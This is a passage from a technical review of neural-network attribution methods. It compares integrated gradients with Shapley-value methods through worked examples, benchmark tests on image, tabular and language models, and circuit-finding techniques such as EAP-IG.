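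The methods already disagree on the function itself, and training a network on it did not make the differences substantially larger. Feng and colleagues published only histograms of the differences, but the size of a difference depends heavily on the term. For $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$, it cannot exceed about 0.28 in this range, while for the maximum it can be much larger. At $x_5 = 2$ and $x_6 = 1.99$, IG gives these features total attributions of about 4.5 and 1.5, and Baseline Shapley gives each about 3.

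### Who decides how to split an interaction

Knowing the function doesn't determine which of those answers is right. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a simpler case, $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline. At $(1,1)$ the output is 2. IG gives the features 4/3 and 2/3, and Baseline Shapley gives them 3/2 and 1/2. Multiplying each feature by its slope gives 2 and 2, which add up to twice the output. An experimenter who treats any one of these attributions as correct will count the others as wrong.

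Some benchmarks define the right attribution as the quantity the tested method is meant to compute. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies simulated groups of agents and not neural networks, takes a finely computed path integral as the truth, and its own path method matches it almost perfectly. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) tests its algorithm on multilinear functions for which it can compute Shapley quantities exactly. Both are reasonable checks that an algorithm computes what it is meant to compute, but they can't show that a path integral or a Shapley value is the right thing to compute.

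Katakam treats slope times value as the correct attribution on the nonlinear tasks, which can penalize IG and Baseline Shapley even when they are calculated exactly. For example, one of the scores in the interaction task is $x_0x_1 + x_2$. At $(1, 1, 0.8)$, slope times value gives 1, 1 and 0.8, so $x_2$ ranks last. IG and Baseline Shapley both give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so $x_2$ ranks first. Koenen and Wright object to benchmarks of this kind, arguing that gradients are the wrong standard for methods that divide up an output.

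The right attribution is less open to dispute when the function is additive, when some features have no effect on it, or when the relevant features are interchangeable, as in AttributionLab. IG and Baseline Shapley give the same answers in those cases if they share a baseline, so experiments can reveal bad approximations and badly chosen baselines. For $x_1x_2^2$, an experimenter could measure how the output changes when each feature is switched off completely, or how it grows as both features rise together. Both measurements have definite results, but choosing between them already favors one way of dividing the credit.

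## Tests on trained image and language networks

Nobody knows the right attribution for an ordinary trained network, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Five kinds of test are common, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Test | What the experimenters do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Compare the top-ranked pixels with a hand-drawn outline of the object | The network recognizes the object from pixels inside the outline |
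| Weight randomization | Replace some trained weights with random ones and see whether the attribution changes | An explanation should depend on what the network learned |
| Deletion and insertion | Remove features in order of rank, or add them to a blank input, and track the output | Outputs for partly blank inputs show what matters in normal ones |
| Retraining | Remove the top-ranked features from all the data and train a new network | The new network needs the same features as the old one |
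| Axiom check | Generate an input on which some feature should get no credit | The generated feature really has no effect |

### Localization in larger networks

Explanations don't reliably improve as vision networks grow. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. The largest network in a family scored best in only 11 of 90 comparisons with smaller networks of the same family. There was no significant difference in 48 of the comparisons, and most of the significant differences were small.

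One of their scores is the share of the $K$ top-ranked pixels that fall inside an outline covering $K$ pixels. For comparison, a random ranking would score, on average, the share of the image that the outline covers. The table shows the range of scores over the 11 networks.

| Images | Random ranking | IG | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | about 0.18 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.20–0.23 |
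| Pets | about 0.30 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | about 0.01 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

Both methods did only slightly better than chance, although most of the networks classified the images well. Either the attributions are poor or the networks use something outside the outlines, and the test can't show which. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the collapsed-lung networks rely partly on irrelevant cues in the X-rays.

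IG and GradientSHAP never differed by more than 0.004 on this score. Despite its name, GradientSHAP is a path method. It averages gradients at random points between random baselines and a slightly noisy copy of the input, much as expected gradients does. The close scores therefore aren't evidence that path methods and Shapley values agree.

### Randomizing the weights

Cedro and Chlebus also replaced the weights in ten randomly chosen layers with random values and measured how much the attributions changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means no remaining correlation. Across six networks, IG scored between 0.67 and 0.80 and GradientSHAP between 0.77 and 0.93, so both methods depend on the trained weights.

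GradientSHAP's higher scores may partly reflect its random sampling, since two runs on an unchanged network would also differ. IG, by contrast, understates the change because it multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. New weights don't change that distance, so some of the photograph's pattern remains. The plain gradient lacks this factor, and it changed more than IG did in five of the six networks.

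Failing this test is serious, because an attribution that doesn't depend on the weights can't explain what the network learned. Passing it means much less, since a program that returned new random numbers every time would get an almost perfect score.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and averages the network's output over the steps. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a low average is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) reports an average of 0.27 for IG on a photograph of an albatross. That is roughly the average if the output for the correct class stayed at 1 until 27% of the pixels were replaced, then dropped to 0. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the top-ranked features first, so a high average is better.

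The kind of pixels used to replace deleted ones can change which attribution method scores better. *MambaLIFT* (2026) compared its own method with another on two versions of the image network VMamba, using 1,000 images. Its method scored better on both versions when the average color replaced deleted pixels. When blurred pixels replaced them, it no longer did so on both, even though the attributions were the same.

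Deletion also runs the network on unrealistic mixtures, which is the usual objection to Baseline Shapley. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random deletions to show that the output falls both because the network loses the information in the deleted pixels and because the isolated gaps make the image unlike anything in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of changes and that training prepare the network for those changes. Most deletion tests on ordinary image networks don't meet this standard.

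### Does deletion favor Shapley values?

If deleted features take their baseline values, every input in the test is a corner of the box between the baseline and the original input. Baseline Shapley, unlike IG, depends only on the model's outputs at these corners, so the test's design favors Baseline Shapley.

Even so, the Shapley ranking doesn't always get the best score. In a special case of a general example from Hama and colleagues, the output is $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 - 1.5x_1x_2$, the baseline is zero and every feature equals 1. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, but inserting feature 3 before feature 2 gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a better score. This can happen because a Shapley value averages over all orderings, while the test uses only one. IG gives the same values as Shapley here because the function is multilinear,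 so it does no better.

When integrated gradients (IG) and baseline Shapley rank features differently, one can score better on deletion and the other on insertion. For example, for $\min(x_1,x_2) + 0.4x_3$ at $(1,3,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $(1, 0, 0.4)$ and ranks the features 1, 3, 2. Baseline Shapley gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$ and ranks feature 3 last.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Outputs during insertion |
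|---|---|---|
| IG: 1, 3, 2 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 1.4 |
| Baseline Shapley: 1, 2, 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0, 1, 1.4 |

Integrated gradients (IG) performs better on the deletion test, and Baseline Shapley performs better on the insertion test. Once feature 1 has been deleted, deleting feature 2 has no further effect, but inserting feature 1 has no effect until feature 2 is also inserted.

These tests can't settle the basic dispute over how to split an interaction. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives the features shares of 2/3 and 1/3, while Baseline Shapley gives them equal shares. The output is 0 unless both features are present, so the score is the same whichever feature is ranked first, and the tests can't distinguish the two attributions.

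Hama and colleagues also prove that both methods find the best possible ranking when the output is a smooth increasing function of a sum of single-feature terms, as in logistic regression. The tests can therefore distinguish the methods only on more complicated networks.

### Direct comparisons

Hama and colleagues gave KernelSHAP and IG the same baselines, which makes theirs one of the fairest comparisons. They tested the methods on one small network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features and another that predicts invariant mass from 16 measurements of colliding electrons. IG used 500 points on its path. KernelSHAP used 120,000 samples for each house, and for the collisions it evaluated all 65,536 coalitions, which gives exact values.

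Each score in the table is the area between the output curve and a straight line joining its ends. Higher scores are better for both tests.

| Data and baseline | Insertion: KernelSHAP | Insertion: IG | Deletion: KernelSHAP | Deletion: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, similar house | 0.628 | 0.572 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| Collisions, similar collision | 18.5 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Collisions, random collision | 30.4 | 28.4 | 11.8 | 10.6 |
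| Collisions, average values | 23.5 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

KernelSHAP led in every comparison, as expected, because the test uses KernelSHAP's corners. On the collisions, IG trailed by 1% to 3% when the baseline was a similar collision and by about 6% to 10% with the other baselines. This fits the earlier finding that the gap between the methods shrinks quickly as the baseline approaches the input.

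Unrealistic mixtures of inputs affected the scores. The collisions in the data have invariant masses between 2 and 110 GeV, but one random pair had an insertion score of more than 150 GeV because the network's output was extreme for a mixture of the two. Both methods correctly identified the features responsible, so they explained the network well even where its output made no physical sense.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) compared IG with Shapley values estimated by sampling. It used three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, NFNet-F0 and two versions of VGG16. The researchers deleted patches from 5,000 images, but ran Shapley sampling on only 500 of them because it requires so much computation. Shapley sampling performed better than IG on all three networks.

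That result supports the complaint that Shapley values take too much computation. It doesn't confirm that unrealistic hybrids make Shapley explanations worse than IG's, but it can't refute that complaint either, because the test also uses unrealistic hybrids. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit back through the layers by fixed rules, matched sampling on one version of VGG16, did slightly worse on the other and better on NFNet-F0. A high deletion score therefore doesn't require Shapley values or their axioms.

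Direct comparisons on vision transformers mostly involve path methods. Murphy and Shrestha repeated their test on the transformer ViT-B/16, inserting and deleting pixels with positive attributions. Reveal-IG scored 0.495, Blur IG 0.269, Guided IG 0.243 and IG 0.209. IG was also the weakest of the four on the convolutional network ResNet-50, so changing the path helped on both architectures.

They also removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the sum of each set's attributions predicted the change in output. For an additive function with a matching baseline, the correlation would be 1. IG's correlation was about 0.02 on both networks, and the best method, Reveal-IG, reached 0.08. Mismatched baselines may partly explain these low values, since IG started from a zero baseline while the other image tests replaced pixels with blurred ones. But correlations this small strongly support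 the warning that an attribution is a poor guide to what happens when several features change.

IG took about 0.165 seconds per image with 50 steps on ResNet-50, and Reveal-IG took about 1.1 seconds.

### Retraining without the top features

Experimenters can also replace the top-ranked features throughout the data, train a new network on the altered data and measure how much performance drops. Retraining avoids testing a network on inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) summarizes a 2019 benchmark of this kind, in which many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance.

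Hama and colleagues ran the test on their two tabular problems. The error grew almost linearly as they removed features, so the features that KernelSHAP and IG ranked highest seemed to matter hardly more than the rest. IG even did slightly better than KernelSHAP on the house prices.

The new network can often recover the removed information from other features, so this result is weaker evidence against both methods than it appears. In the collision data, only 8 of the 16 measurements are independent, and the others can be calculated from them. If the original network relied on a particle's energy, removing the energy does little damage, because a new network can work it out from the momentum. The test therefore measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature rather than whether the original network used it.

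In images, the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues show in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). If an attribution picks out a bird perfectly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to recognize birds from that shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the perfect attribution gets a bad score. Their alternative fills the gaps from neighboring pixels, which makes the shape harder to detect. It also skips retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

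### Checking axioms on generated inputs

A proof that a method satisfies an axiom doesn't guarantee that the software implementing it does. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, check this with images they generate using the network itself. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels in one patch until the network gives a high score to label A. They then create a second patch that raises the score for a different label B but barely changes A's score, whether or not the first patch is present. An explanation of label A should give the second patch no credit.

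On 1,000 such images, DeepSHAP scored 1.03 and IG 0.53, where 0 is ideal. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, scored 0.05. In another test, the image had one patch for each of two labels, and the attribution should have moved from one patch to the other when the label changed. The overlap between the attributions for the two labels was 0.51 for DeepSHAP and 0.34 for IG, where 1 means they were identical.

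The results support the objection that DeepSHAP's shortcut gives up the properties that make Shapley values attractive. They are weaker evidence against IG. The second patch has no effect when it is fully present or fully absent, but it may have one when it is half faded in. A small example is

$$f = x_1 + 4x_1x_2(1-x_2),$$

which equals $x_1$ whenever $x_2$ is 0 or 1. With a zero baseline and both features equal to 1, Baseline Shapley gives $(1, 0)$ and IG gives $(5/3, -2/3)$. IG hasn't broken the dummy axiom, because the function does depend on $x_2$ between the two ends.

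This test also favors Baseline Shapley by construction, because exact Shapley values would pass almost automatically with whole patches as players and the noise as the baseline. The generated patches aren't perfect either, since removing a supposedly irrelevant patch still changed the output by about 7%.

### How often the methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give users different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, two methods typically rank about one in three pairs of features in opposite orders.

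Much of this disagreement can come from the baselines, as simulations by Koenen and Wright showed. If exact Baseline Shapley and IG use the same baseline and still disagree, the network must have a nonlinear interaction somewhere in the box. Disagreement is therefore evidence of an interaction only after sampling error and mismatched baselines have been ruled out.

Attribution methods that agree with each other are not necessarily accurate. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested this inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small network to judge the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these features, then explained its outputs with SHAP software, IG and the gradient times the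 input.

They then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted its predictions toward "wonderful" or "awful". Rank correlations among the attribution methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the measured shift were only 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for IG and 0.197 for the gradient times the input. None of the methods significantly predicted the direction of the shift.

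SHAP and IG tied, which suggests that the choice between them mattered little here. The low correlations are harder to interpret, because the attributions explained the small sentiment network while the experiment changed GPT-2's output. The two networks may use the features differently.

The same experimenters edited sentences to add or remove an emotional phrase, then tested how well the attributions identified the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for removals. The low score for removals is consistent with a weakness of both families of methods, which give almost no credit to a feature near its baseline. Removing a word leaves its feature at zero, and the average baseline is also close to zero when most features are usually inactive.

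### Explaining text

Tests on text have the same replacement problem as tests on images. *ICE* (2026) compared explanations of several language models with random selections of words, using two ways to remove a word. On short film reviews, deleting words made the explanations look better than the other method did. On long reviews, the opposite was true for most models.

In 18 of 56 English tests that deleted words, the explanations did worse than random selections. Most of these explanations used plain gradients, which often gave the most credit to minor words at the start of a sentence. This supports the original argument against using the slope at one point, but it doesn't test integrated gradients (IG), the path method meant to fix that problem.

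Some comparisons don't measure faithfulness. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares IG and SHAP on the language model DistilBERT by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction. People may prefer an explanation that matches their own reasoning, even if the model reasons differently. In three language models, *ICE* found that the correlations between agreement with human explanations and measured faithfulness were all below 0.04 in absolute value.

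### Finding circuits in language models

Researchers also use integrated gradients to find circuits in language models, the small sets of components that carry out a particular task. In the standard method, activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", and on a corrupted prompt with different names. They then copy one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that this takes a separate run for every component. A model with 30,000 connections needs 30,000 runs for each prompt.

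Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with one gradient calculation. It multiplies each activation's change between the two prompts by the slope of the output, which gives poor results where the output is flat. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

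$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_v L\Bigl(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\Bigr).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on each, and $L$ measures performance on the task. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of $L$ with respect to the input of component $v$. The score is the change in $u$'s output times the average slope along the line between the two embeddings. *Beyond Patching* (2026) states that the number of runs no longer grows with the number of connections.

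EAP-IG differs slightly from IG applied to a hidden layer. It moves the prompt's embeddings in a straight line, but the hidden activations can follow a curve, so the scores needn't satisfy completeness. Suppose a hidden unit computes $h = x^2$, the output is $h^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The output rises by 1, but the slope with respect to $h$ is $2x^2$, which averages 2/3 along the line, so the unit's score is only 2/3. Moving $h$ in a straight line would give it a score of 1.

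Interpolating the activations restores completeness, but it requires a separate path for each layer and seems to work less well than interpolating the input. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits, measures how much of a model's performance survives when only the top-ranked components remain intact. Interpolating the input scored higher in nine of 11 combinations of models and tasks, tied in one and scored lower in one. The models were GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Completeness doesn't appear to help much when the goal is to rank components.

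Integrated gradients (IG) improves on a single gradient, but a better rule for passing credit backward can do the same without a path and with less computation. *RelP* (2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The circuits it found were about as faithful as those from IG. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested relevance patching with Llama 3.1 on five of the benchmark's tasks, where it ranked first on three and second on two.

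EAP-IG can also differ from activation patching without being wrong. Suppose either of two components is enough to complete a task. Patching one at a time has no effect, so both look useless. If the output is $h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$ and both activations change together in a straight line, EAP-IG gives each component half the credit. An experimenter who judges EAP-IG only by its match with single patches would count this as an error, although a circuit with neither component would fail.

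A circuit's good score doesn't show that it is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits of 5% of the full size in GPT-2 and in Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Circuits scored between 0.60 and 1.06 on the task used to find them and between $-0.47$ and 0.55 on a different task, so they were fairly specific. But circuits found using an equal mix of prompts from two tasks scored between 0.46 and 1.25 on each task. A researcher who didn't know the prompts were mixed could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.
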